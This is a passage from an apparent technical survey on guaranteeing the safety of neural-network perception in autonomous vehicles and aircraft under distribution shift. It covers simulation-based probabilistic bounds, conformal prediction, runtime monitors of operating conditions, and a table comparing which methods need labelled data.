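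where P is a mixture of uniform distributions over regions explored in simulation, Q is any distribution at all, and c is a fixed share. Watson and colleagues' starting condition for the taxiing aircraft had a similar form, with c = 0.1.

Three small networks learn to predict y from x, and their highest and lowest predictions form an upper bound U(x) and a lower bound L(x). Sherlock, a tool that verifies networks by analyzing their internals, finds the point where the bounds are furthest apart. The researchers run 200 simulations around that point and retrain the networks. After 20 rounds, Sherlock finds the lowest value of L in the explored regions. The method thus proves properties of the small networks while treating the system itself as a black box.

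The training penalises scores outside the bounds by the square of the excess, and penalises the gap between the bounds by β times its width. (This β is unrelated to the one above.) At the lowest total penalty, the average excess above U is β/2. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a score exceeds U by λβ or more is then at most

(β/2) / (λβ) = 1/(2λ).

The same holds below L, so a score falls outside the widened bounds with probability at most 1/λ. Dutta and colleagues set λ to 20, so a score falls within the bounds with probability at least 95 per cent. Their proof assumes that training reaches the exact minimum for the worst distribution in the family. In practice, they trained the networks on 4,200 simulations, and the theorem does not account for that limited sample.

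For each of ten simulated robots, the lower bound on performance held in over 99 per cent of 20,000 new runs. Dutta and colleagues also compared their prediction intervals with conformal ones after changing the distribution of starting conditions. This comparison is weak evidence of robustness to a shift, because the shift was apparently too mild to do any harm. The average coverage of standard conformal prediction was 94.8 per cent with the shift and 94.7 per cent without it. With the shift, the new method covered at least 99 per cent for all ten robots, while standard conformal prediction fell short of 95 per cent for six. Some of the new intervals were also much wider than the conformal ones. For a robot that balances a pendulum, they were 35 times as wide as those from robust conformal prediction.

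The family covers new starting conditions and system parameters, such as a car's maximum braking power. It covers new lighting only if the simulator includes lighting among those conditions and reproduces its effect on the network.

In *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) offer a comparable guarantee. They start with incomplete information about the inputs' distributions and how the inputs are related, and carry it through each layer of the network. The resulting bounds hold for every distribution consistent with that information. However, the analyst needs the network's weights as well as the information about the inputs, which is hard to provide for camera images.

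### Monitors of operating conditions

A vehicle can also watch for conditions in which its guarantee may not hold, then slow down or hand over control. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies three types of monitor to camera-based landing. The first checks the operating conditions, the second rejects images unlike the training data, and the third looks for unusual behaviour in the network's outputs or internal state. The guard for TaxiNet, which reads the neurons, is of the third type.

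Torfah (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, defines the task of a monitor that sees only part of what is happening. Let d(x) be the probability of a situation x, μ(o | x) the probability that the monitor then observes o, and r(x) the risk. The monitor should raise an alarm if

Σ_x d(x) × μ(o | x) × r(x)

exceeds a chosen limit. Dividing the sum by the probability of o gives the average risk when the monitor observes o.

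Suppose the braking car's monitor observes only whether the wipers are on, and that they are on 90 per cent of the time in rain and 5 per cent in dry weather. In the drier city, the three-frame car fails in 6.1 per cent of approaches with the wipers on and 0.19 per cent with them off. If the car hands over to the driver whenever the wipers are on, it still drives itself 78 per cent of the time, and its failure rate when doing so falls from 1.5 to 0.19 per cent.

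Distribution shift also affects the monitor. In the rainier city, a dry windscreen is a less reliable sign of dry weather, and the failure rate with the wipers off is 1.0 per cent, five times the rate the monitor's designers calculated. Torfah compares monitors based on single probabilities with monitors based on intervals. An interval that included the probability of rain in both cities would have accounted for the higher failure rate.

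*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a way to train a monitor in simulation. Engineers run the black-box system in VerifAI and check each run against a temporal-logic specification, which can refer to events that the vehicle can't observe. A decision tree then learns to recognise dangerous conditions from what the vehicle can observe. The simulator supplies all the labels, so the quality of the simulated conditions limits the quality of the monitor. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) also addresses cases where true labels are unavailable at run time.

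### Which methods need new labels

Labeling images from the new environment takes a lot of work, because someone has to establish the vehicle's true state for each one. Methods that don't use these labels need some other information or assumption.

| Method | Labelled data from the new environment | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian check by Peper and colleagues | Yes, before use | Enough images in every important state |
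| Adaptive conformal prediction | Yes, throughout use | True answers that arrive quickly |
| Robust conformal prediction | No | A known limit on the size of the shift |
| Synthetic data by Rahaman and colleagues | No | An observable quantity that captures the change, and a limit on the generator's error |
| Family of distributions by Dutta and colleagues | No | A realistic simulator and a family that includes the new conditions |
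| Shield by Scarbro and Mangal | No | New error rates inside the old intervals |
| Monitor trained in simulation | No | Simulated conditions that resemble the real ones |

Some changes can't be detected without labels. If a mechanic knocks an aircraft's camera one degree to the side, each image looks like a normal picture from an aircraft with a slightly different heading. A monitor that examines single images can't detect the change, and the network may report the same confidence as before, but every estimate of the heading is off by a degree. Someone has to compare the estimates with an independent measurement of the aircraft's true heading to find the error.
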